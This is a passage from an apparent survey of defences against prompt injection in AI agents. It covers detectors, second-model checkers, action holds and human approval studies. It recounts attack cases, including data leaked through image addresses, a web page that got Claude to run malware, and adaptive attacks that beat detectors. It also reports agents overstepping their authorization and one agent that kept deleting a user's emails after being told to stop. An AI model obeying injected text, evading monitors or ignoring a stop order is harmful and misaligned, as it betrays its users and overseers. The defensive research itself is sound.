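However, the survey could find only wording similar to what was already on its list, so it would have missed attacks in other languages, disguised text and unfamiliar approaches. Chen and colleagues found their examples partly with a classifier, and only 4,180 of their 38,675 attacks (11%) were mainly of the familiar type that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions. A phrase list built from the 54 templates would probably do much worse on that collection.

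### Hidden text as a warning sign

About 70% of the confirmed cases in the web survey were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and descriptive information for search engines. The other 4,608 were in the main body. When the researchers later opened those pages, styling hid 2,703 of the instructions and visitors could see only 236. Most of the rest had disappeared by then. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help to detect injected text.

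Hidden text is suspicious when it also gives orders to an AI system. Hiding alone isn't enough, because every web page has headers and most have other information that visitors never see. Murray's tool requires both signs, and its false-alarm rate was about 0.092%, or roughly one document in 1,100, in an evaluation that covered 3,402 documents. A scanner that reads only extracted text can't tell whether the text was hidden, so it would treat Murray's own paper, which openly prints many examples of injected text, like a paper that hides them.

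Other data suggest that attackers hide their text less often. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the text was in plain sight in 37.8% of the cases in the team's monitoring data. The article also opens with a visible notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples below, which is a harmless instruction on a page full of attack phrases.

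Converting a web page to plain text can remove the evidence that some of its text was hidden. The page's original code shows that a passage is a comment or has invisible styling, but in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages with different injected instructions, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when given plain text and 1.1% of the time when given the original code. Small models followed them 8% of the time when given plain text.

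These tests covered only summaries, so they don't measure the risk for an agent with tools. They do suggest that software should compare the visible text with the extracted text before it discards the page's code. An investigator also needs the original page, because a log of only the extracted text can't show which parts were hidden.

### Would these checks have caught the early cases?

A check for hidden text would have flagged the zero-size text on the Bing Chat test pages, but not the visible request on the page that hijacked Claude.

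Lists of override phrases would probably have missed both the Bard document, which read like an office notice, and the computer-use page, which read like a plain request for help. A broader set of patterns might have done better on Bard. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that attempts to send out data are also easy to catch, because they tend to contain distinctive material such as an attacker's web address. But Bard's leak used a Google address, which shared documents often contain.

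A second model acting as a judge would have had a better chance of catching the text on the computer-use page, because it could assess the requested action as well as the wording. But requests to download and open programs are common on websites, so the judge would have had to detect that this one was addressed to the computer rather than to a person. HiddenLayer's test would have been harder to judge, because the user had told Claude to follow the document's instructions.

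### Why a good score may not transfer

A detector that flags every text catches every attack, so detection rates mean little without the false-alarm rate. Liu therefore compared 15 classifiers at thresholds where each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

A classifier called PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a test that puts injected text into emails, tables and programming advice. It caught 2.1% in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, so it had been trained on material very similar to the BIPIA test.

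In another test, training on some of the attacks didn't help PIGuard, whose training data had included them only as short prompts. When Liu placed attacks inside product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, which had been trained on documents and tool results containing planted instructions, was the best classifier on both sets of agent tasks. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in the product records, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

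At their normal settings, the classifiers' false-alarm rates on harmless tool results ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard flagged a message that said only that a password had been updated. If flagged results stopped a task, PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) discusses how a classifier trained only on injection text can come to treat attack vocabulary as malicious, which is one known cause of false alarms. This can't explain the password message, which contains no such vocabulary.

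Long pages make false alarms more likely. *WAInjectBench* (2025) gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags 2.48% of text passages. If pages average 6.7 passages and one flagged passage is enough to block a page, the detector would block about 15.5% of harmless pages (1 − 0.9752⁶·⁷ ≈ 0.155), assuming the errors are independent.

### How current detectors perform

Chen and colleagues published newer measurements in October 2026. Most of their attacks came from real websites. They paired each attacked page with a clean copy so that a detector couldn't do well just by recognising suspicious topics. The table covers pages in Markdown format, and its detection rates are derived from the reported accuracy, combined scores and false-alarm rates.

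| Detector | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, normal threshold | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, strict threshold | 84% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | About 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 94% | 68.7% |

Haiku 4.5 caught as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard at its normal threshold, but it also flagged more than two-thirds of the clean pages, so the share of attacks caught is not enough to compare them. The judges were not given the user's request, which might have helped them tell a harmless instruction from an attack.

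BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier that the researchers trained themselves, costs about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading general models. However, they trained it on other pages from the same collection as the test pages, so, judging by Liu's results, it may do worse on pages from other sources. The test may also make every detector look better than it is, because models were used to identify which pages contained a real attack, and any injected text they missed was left out of the collection.

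### Attackers who adapt

The tests so far used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can change the text and try again. Chen and colleagues measured the difference by putting the classifier BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the classifier flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page.

| | Without the classifier | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
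| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completes its task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The classifier blocked about 95% of the pages with the original attacks. It lowered the success rate of an attacker with eight attempts by about 19 percentage points, but that of an attacker with 64 attempts by only nine. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by nearly seven points.

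*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that adaptive attackers beat four detectors most of the time, often with text that did not look harmful. A scanner sensitive enough to catch such text would also block many ordinary pages.

### The case for using a weak sign

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a limited but useful part of a wider defence, because they are fairly easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks. Most of the injected text that Google found on the web was unsophisticated.

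Weak signs are also more useful in combination. In a hypothetical case where suspicious wording appears in one in 50 ordinary documents and hidden text in one in 20, only one ordinary document in 1,000 has both if the two are unrelated. But a system that requires both will miss every attack written in visible text, including the one on Claude.

A system can instead count each sign as evidence of an attack. A visible request to install something might be too common to block, but it would be stronger evidence if the agent then began a download the user hadn't asked for. Unit 42 recommends combining the apparent purpose of a text, its visibility and the behaviour that follows. Liu regards detectors as filters to use alongside defences that limit what untrusted text can affect.

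False alarms matter less in a review than in a live product. A live scanner that flags 7.4% of clean pages repeatedly interrupts people's work. An investigator checking a dozen pages from one suspicious session would expect less than one false alert from the same scanner, and could read any flagged page in a few minutes. If the page contains instructions to an AI system, the investigator can compare them with what the assistant did next.

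## Checking what the agent does against what it was asked

To find out whether an agent obeyed injected text, an investigator has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. An action that doesn't serve the request is a task deviation. This is the warning sign most closely tied to the harm, because the harm comes from what the agent does for the attacker.

*Get my drift?* (2024) uses "task drift" more narrowly, to mean a departure from the user's instructions caused by text from an outside source. Its detector compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads that text. Investigators are more likely to have a log of the agent's actions than a record of this activity, and the log often doesn't show why the agent acted.

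### Asking a second model

A second language model can check for task deviations by comparing each of the agent's actions with the user's request. Meta released a tool that does this, AlignmentCheck, in April 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes it as experimental, although Meta already used the wider set of safeguards it belongs to in production. In an example from Meta, a user wants to book an appointment and send a confirmation email, and the agent tries to attach a malicious file to the email. The second model writes that the earlier steps fit the request but the attachment doesn't.

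Some products run a check like this before each action. In Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic approves or rejects each action the browsing agent proposes (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). After a rejection the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. OpenAI's monitoring instead runs alongside the agent and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that a flag means someone should review the actions, but doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

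If the second model reads the same web page as the agent, the injected text may mislead it too. Google therefore gives its second model, the critic, only a description of the proposed action. Anthropic made a similar choice for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It also doesn't receive Claude's own comments, because they might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. If a file tells the agent to send secret keys to an outside address and the agent tries to, the checker can reject the action without having read the file, because the user never asked for it.

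This protection keeps the checker from seeing tool results, so when the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. An investigator can get around this by checking the actions first and reading the tool results afterwards.

Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might have asked Claude to tidy up some code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the change history.

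These rates are for single actions, and false blocks add up over a session as false alarms do over a long page. If errors were independent, a harmless session with 100 such calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false block.

Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection specifically, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check contributed. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

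### Deviation without an attacker

As Gray Swan's tests of Beam showed, agents also overstep when nobody has attacked them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 sessions, 200 from each of three models, in which the agent had gone beyond what it was allowed to do. Three other language models assessed the first overstep in each session and judged, by majority vote, that 97.4% of these actions were helping with the user's task. The exact figure is uncertain because the assessors gave nearly every case the same label, which makes it hard to know how well they would have recognised an exception.

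Checking whether an action serves the user's request is a better test for a hijack than checking whether the user permitted it. An agent that finishes a job with a password it happened to find has exceeded its permission but is still working for the user, while an agent that sends the customer list to a stranger probably isn't.

Anthropic's check mainly tests whether the agent had permission to act, because the company designed it to stop overeager behaviour and honest mistakes as well as hijacks. A blocked action in its log is good evidence that the agent was about to do something it shouldn't, but only weak evidence of an attack, so the reviewer still has to look for injected text in what the agent had read.

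### Training a detector on recorded sessions

The other main approach is to train a detector on records of tool calls to learn which sequences tend to occur in hijacked sessions. This requires many sessions whose outcome is known. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, September 2026) provides 12,536 of them, with 71,024 steps in total. All are synthetic sessions written by a Llama model, and they cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

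Each step has one of four labels:

- an ordinary step;
- a step where the agent reads injected text that it later follows;
- a hijacked action;
- a step where the agent reads injected text and refuses to follow it.

In one session, the user wants to apply for a loan and find out the fees. The agent checks the user's credit score and balance, then looks up the fees. The result includes a fake security policy, and the agent responds by adding an outside address to the list of payees. Adding a payee is normal in a banking app, but here it is a deviation because the user asked only about a loan and the address belonged to nobody the user knew.

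The collection also has 1,500 harmless sessions that look suspicious. In one, an email thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address that belongs to the user's own company. Even a large language model mistook harmless lookalikes for attacks when Pinjari and Saint-Germain used one to screen their data.

### Telling an attempt from a success

Another 1,500 sessions contain an attack that the agent refused. They are included because a detector could otherwise score well just by noticing injected text, without checking how the agent responded.

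After an alert, it matters whether the agent obeyed the injected instructions or refused them. If it obeyed, someone has to undo its actions and perhaps warn the people whose data got out.

Failed attacks can also account for most of the alerts. In Anthropic's browser test of late 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, which is about 70 failures for every hijack. At that rate, a detector that flagged a fifth of the failures would raise about 14 alerts about resisted attacks for every hijack.

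Pinjari and Saint-Germain first tried a crude detector with six inputs, including the number of steps, the number of outside recipients and a count of suspicious keywords. It caught 88.0% of hijacks in which every later step served the attacker. It caught only 8.2% when the agent returned to the user's task after one or two bad steps, and 23.1% when the agent worked normally for a while before a single hijacked action. It also flagged sessions in which the agent resisted an attack almost twice as often as ordinary sessions.

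In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) then trained a more capable detector of the same name. Software converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning and adds four facts about the addresses in the agent's action, such as whether an email is going to someone outside the user's contacts and organisation. A small neural network then processes the whole session, so it can connect an odd payment with a document the agent opened several steps earlier. DriftNet classifies the session and labels each step, so an investigator can see what to undo and which source to distrust.

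In a test on 1,722 sessions with unfamiliar tasks, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 hijacks and flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks. It wrongly flagged 14 of the other 729 sessions. In 11 of the 12 hijacks it missed, the agent acted only within the user's own systems, for example by freezing a card or moving an email to a folder, so there was no outside recipient for DriftNet to detect.

The results are impressive, but they may depend heavily on how the data was made. The invented names and companies in AgentDrift tend to match particular types of session. The invented user alone was enough to tell hijacked sessions from the rest 86.9% of the time, and the text DriftNet reads includes those names. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge this, and say their results establish nothing about real agents or about attackers who know of the detector.

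### How many alerts are true

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts if hijacks are rare. The *base rate* is the share of all sessions that are really hijacked, and *precision* is the share of alerts that are true. Precision depends on the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* (the share of hijacks that the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of ordinary sessions that it flags):

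precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both hijacked and flagged, and the denominator adds to this the share that are ordinary but flagged by mistake.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several detectors on AgentDrift in October 2026. One was a simple statistical model that used the tools the agent had called and features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. It scored a randomly chosen hijacked session higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 88% of the time. It caught 77.1% of hijacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of ordinary sessions.

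At a base rate of 2%, the calculation for 1,000 sessions is:

1. There are 20 hijacked sessions and 980 ordinary ones.
2. The detector flags 77.1% of the 20, which is about 15.
3. It also flags 19.2% of the 980, which is about 188.
4. That makes about 203 alerts, of which 15 are true, so the precision is about 7.6%.

An analyst would have to read about 12 false alerts for each true one, and would still miss five hijacks.

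The detector's likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of a warning sign, leads to the same result. An alert is about four times as likely in a hijacked session as in an ordinary one (77.1 / 19.2 ≈ 4), so it raises the odds of a hijack from 1:49 to about 1:12. For half the alerts to be true at this base rate, the ratio would have to be 49.

The table applies the formula to the same detector at other base rates.

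| Base rate | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

Published tests tend to fall near the top of this table. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Nobody knows the base rate for real agents, and it may be well below 2%.

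The base rate also depends on how the sessions were selected. If three in ten of the sessions that customers complain about are hijacked, an alert on one of them is more likely true than false. A detector that is hopeless for monitoring a whole company can therefore still be quite useful to an investigator with a short list of suspicious sessions.

The mix of ordinary sessions affects precision almost as much. AgentDrift's harmless lookalikes made up 27% of the ordinary sessions in this test. Precision would have been 11.7% without them and 3.9% if every ordinary session had been a lookalike. A company whose agents pay invoices and forward documents all day should expect more false alerts than one whose agents mostly look things up.

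Going by its own published figures, DriftNet would do much better. It wrongly flagged 14 of 947 ordinary sessions, or about 1.5%, if resisted attacks are counted as ordinary. At a 2% base rate, the formula gives a precision of about 58%, so around four in ten alerts would be false. This assumes that DriftNet works as well elsewhere as it did on AgentDrift.

### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues tested that assumption by training detectors on AgentDrift and running them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. None did better than chance, with ranking scores between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector from the worked example flagged hijacked sessions about as often as ordinary ones (22.5% versus 22.4%).

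One of the detectors was a reconstruction of DriftNet's design, because DriftNet's code had not been released. Trained on AgentDrift, it scored 0.998 on that dataset and 0.48 on AgentDojo. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same design on AgentDojo instead, it scored 0.956 on tasks it hadn't seen. The design could therefore detect the hijacks in AgentDojo, but what it had learned from AgentDrift didn't help it find them.

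Shortcuts in the data probably explain part of this. In AgentDrift, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and under 5% of the hijacked ones, a difference unrelated to how hijacked agents behave. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases were almost enough to identify the attacked sessions.

The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, including their tasks and their definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference caused the worse results. It also tested the move from one benchmark to the other in only one direction.

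New tools can cause false alarms even within one benchmark. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the detector in the worked example, its false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A company that gives its agents new tools could see a similar increase, though a change in training largely prevented the increase in another detector. A cue is also unreliable if an attacker can influence it.

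### How AlignmentCheck compared

AlignmentCheck needs no training on either benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, its ranking score was 0.86 with Llama and 0.82 with Claude. On AgentDojo, it was 0.93 with both models.

Even a good ranking needs a rule for when to raise an alert. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it finds any action that serves a goal the user didn't set. The table shows the results of that rule, including its precision at a 2% base rate.

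| Model | Benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | Ordinary sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

With the open model, more than nine in ten alerts would be false on both benchmarks. Sonnet 5.5 did far better on AgentDojo, but it was tested on only 392 ordinary sessions, so the true share of its alerts that are correct could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%. It had the most false alarms of all on AgentDrift. The AgentDojo results may also overstate how well AlignmentCheck works, because Meta had already evaluated it on that benchmark.

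AlignmentCheck was better at ignoring attacks that failed. Of nearly 5,000 unsuccessful attacks in AgentDojo, it flagged 6.3% with Sonnet 5.5 and 21.2% with the open model. A detector that looked at the words in the record, trained on AgentDojo, flagged 30.8%. These results fit the idea that judging actions tracks the hijack itself more closely than reading content does, although Abbasi and colleagues say their design can't prove it.

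All these results come from an audit of finished sessions, so "caught" means that a detector identified the hijack after the agent had sent the money or the data. The study didn't test whether the same methods would work as well before each action, when the later steps that might confirm a suspicion haven't happened yet.

### Where it would have helped in the early cases

Task deviation is a strong sign in the malware demonstration on Claude, where the user had asked only to see a web page. A second model given only that request and the list of commands could have flagged the deviation when Claude made the file executable, before launching it. A detector trained on AgentDrift would be a poor choice here because its training would not have covered the tools for operating a desktop.

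The sign is much weaker in Martin's test, where the user told Claude to set up software by following a document. A checker would have to read the document to tell which commands belong in a normal setup, but then it would also read whatever had persuaded Claude. Anthropic instructs its checker to judge an action by its real effect instead of its wording. Such a checker should have flagged wiping the file system if it had decoded the disguised command, but it might well have let a less drastic command through.

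In the Bard leak, the log of tool calls would have looked normal, because fetching the document was part of the user's request. But the reply contained an image the user hadn't asked for. A checker would have found this only if its designers had counted writing an image address as an action.

The method is of little use against the Bing Chat scams because the chatbot only talked for the attacker, and a friendly question or an unrequested suggestion can pass as part of a conversation. The exception is the test in which injected text corrupted Bing Chat's searches, where comparing the search queries with the user's question would have exposed the hijack.

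## Pausing on the kind of action instead of on suspicion

Scanners and second models have to judge whether something looks wrong, and they are often mistaken. A product can also *hold* every action of certain kinds, whatever the agent seems to intend. A held action is paused before it takes effect so that someone can check or cancel it. Actions to hold might include sending data to a new destination, running a newly downloaded file and entering a password.

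According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an agent ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Almost any text can influence an agent, and OpenAI compares recognising a well-written attack to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The dangerous abilities are easier to list. OpenAI's analogy is a company that limits the refunds its support staff can give because it expects customers to fool them now and then.

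The software around the model has to enforce the pause, because the model can disregard an instruction to pause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly choosing a rule for each of five kinds of action: money transfers, deletions, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

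### What holds would have done in the early cases

Pausing image requests to unfamiliar sites would have stopped Rehberger's demonstration on Bing Chat. Microsoft's list of permitted sites blocked such requests permanently, which limited the leak but did not stop the hijack.

Bard's list allowed whole Google domains, so the data could leave through one of them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that trusted sites can also forward a browser to another site. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address, and ChatGPT loads it automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already found it on the public web. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. An address containing the first 20 words of someone's conversation would almost certainly be new, so this rule would have stopped Bard's request from loading automatically even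 though it went to Google.

In the computer-use case, a rule to pause before running any newly downloaded program would have stopped Claude before the malware ran. The rule would have had to cover the command line as well as the desktop, and it would have missed a program that Claude compiled on the machine.

If the hold had required the user's approval, the decision should have been easy, since the user had only wanted to see a web page. But the page called the program a "support tool", and an approval request that repeated this description would have sounded harmless. It would be safer to show the user facts that the attacker can't choose, such as which site the file came from and how recently it arrived. The same problem arises in Martin's test, where a hold on deletions would have covered wiping the file system, but a user who saw only the disguised command might well have approved it.

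In the Bing Chat phishing tests, the only actions that could have been paused were the user's own. ChatGPT now pauses some of the user's clicks too, asking for approval because a link's address can pass on something from the conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. That would help in the test where the link contained the user's name. It would help less against the gift-card scam, where the danger was the fake login page and the address didn't need to contain anything private.

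### Block, ask, delay or isolate

The designer of a hold also has to decide what happens after the pause, or whether to forbid the action altogether.

The strictest choice is to block the action. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting offered to enterprise customers in February 2026 and to personal accounts from early June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that the setting limits browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files for analysis, and turns off agent mode. Injected text can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers, and data may still get out through connected apps. The setting does not change Codex's network access. Because it removes so many features, OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode only for people and organisations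 with sensitive data.

Anthropic blocks a narrower set of actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The automatic check never approves sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks. The user has to run that command personally or leave auto mode. Anthropic says the check also looks up whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent uploads code to it. But this is only partly a fixed rule, because a model classifies whether an action is forbidden.

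More often, the product asks the user before acting. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact information and asks for confirmation. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which carries out web tasks on a remote computer, asks before actions that are hard to undo or that commit the user to something, such as a purchase. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists what to check before agreeing. For the agents that companies build in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that any action that changes something needs human approval by default.

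OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites at first. In August 2026, OpenAI added a form in which the user types the password without the model seeing it, after a second model has checked the destination for signs of phishing. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that the browser then stayed signed in. An agent hijacked during a later task could therefore still misuse the account, because it would already be signed in. OpenAI therefore requires separate confirmation for important actions, and Notebookcheck reports that users confirm bookings and payments one by one.

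A delay lets the action go ahead after a fixed time unless someone cancels it, like the undo button in some email programs. This gives a slower check, such as a detector that needs to see the next few steps, time to finish. The delay achieves nothing if no person or detector is checking the action. It suits an email better than a command whose result the agent needs before it can continue.

Isolation limits what a hijacked agent can reach, though it doesn't pause the agent. Anthropic's advice in October 2024, which Willison (2024) quotes, was mostly about isolation. Anthropic recommended using a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), limiting access to sensitive data, and allowing internet access only to the sites a task requires. It also recommended keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks.

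Rehberger's malware would still have run on a dedicated machine, but there would have been little to steal. Restricting internet access might have cut the malware off from his server, but it would not have kept Claude away from the page, because the user had asked to see it. Isolation also can't protect data that the agent needs for its work, since an assistant that sorts email has to read it. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

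Google combines fixed rules with detection in Workspace, its set of office apps. The rules include user confirmation, cleaning up web addresses, and policies on which tools Gemini may use together. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that one central system controls these rules, so Google's staff can respond to a new attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. For detection, Google uses trained classifiers and language models. It also trains Gemini to ignore injected text.

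### How carefully people approve

Asking the user works only if the user reads the request and understands it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so actual habits may be worse.

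Some people turn the requests off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Users who get requests in Claude Code approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove users are careless. But when Claude presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, so they do object when the question seems worth their time.

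Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

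Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved and allowed only six that a person had stopped. Adding the human reviewers to the check would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't protecting their own code. The company used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers from August 2026. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

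Yan's participants did better. She recruited 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved, but participants faced a decision similar to one in a hijack. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven that went beyond the request.

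Another group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67% of the requests. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so people weren't assigned to groups entirely at random, but setting the rules didn't make people strict.

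Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. It is harder to explain why about a third of those who approved every action let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused 60% of the unwanted ones, while testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways, including how often a refusal was warranted and how the actions were presented. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is much closer to how a real hijack would look.

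Sending a reviewer more requests can therefore reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system has to restrict how often it asks. Otherwise an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests and hide the important one among them.

### Whether people notice the hijack

Someone might approve a single request and still realise later that the agent was working for an attacker. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with 303 people who worked with compromised agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Most of the nine scenarios used indirect prompt injection. Each person did three of them, with one of three kinds of warning:

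- With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual.
- With a reminder beside every reply, 20% did.
- With an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, 25% did.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these percentages are rough. They also include people who were only unsure, and far fewer could describe what had happened. The alerts helped most when checking was easy. In a web search task, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with alerts, but in a travel-booking task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made product.

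Checking harder doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's work, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to find the defect as on tasks where they didn't.

It may be more effective to arrange the work so that fewer bad actions occur in the first place. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, but with a smaller improvement in people's ability to step in once such an action was visible.

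An approval in the log is therefore weak evidence that the user wanted the action. A reviewer should find out what the request said and how many other requests the user had answered that day.

### The cost of holding every new program

Suppose a company's agents install software all day, and the company decides to hold every newly downloaded program before it runs. The assumptions for one month are:

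- The agents launch 2,000 new programs for legitimate reasons and one piece of malware.
- A quick approval takes eight seconds, about the average in Yan's study (142 seconds for 18 decisions).
- A proper check of where a program came from and why the agent wants it takes five minutes.
- The company has already approved 95% of the legitimate programs, and its software can recognise exact copies of them.

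All the numbers except the eight seconds are invented.

| Rule | Holds | Staff time | Share of holds that are malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every new program, approve quickly | 2,001 | 4.4 hours | 0.05% |
| Hold every new program, check properly | 2,001 | 167 hours | 0.05% |
| Hold only programs not yet approved, check properly | 101 | 8.4 hours | 1% |

The quick approvals take little effort but rarely stop the malware. If staff refuse it as often as Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, they will stop it in about one month out of seven. If they refuse it at the 5% rate from long sessions, they will stop it in one month out of 20.

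Checking everything properly would take roughly one full-time employee. Limiting the checks to unfamiliar programs cuts the work to about a day a month, and the reviewer sees few enough requests to take each one seriously. OpenAI's link check likewise pauses only for unfamiliar addresses. The list of approved programs has to identify exact copies, because an attacker can give malware an approved name. Every update then counts as a new program, which adds work.

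The agents also lose time waiting. If someone takes ten minutes on average to answer a hold, the wait adds up to about 333 hours a month under the first two rules and 17 under the third.

### Harms that nobody listed

An attacker can't get past a fixed rule with better wording, which is a large advantage over a detector. A rule that holds every new program treats polite and crude requests the same way, even when the kind of attack is new. A company can also test the rule in advance by having an agent launch a harmless new program.

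A hold also leaves a record of what the agent tried to do, which a reviewer can use even if someone refused the request.

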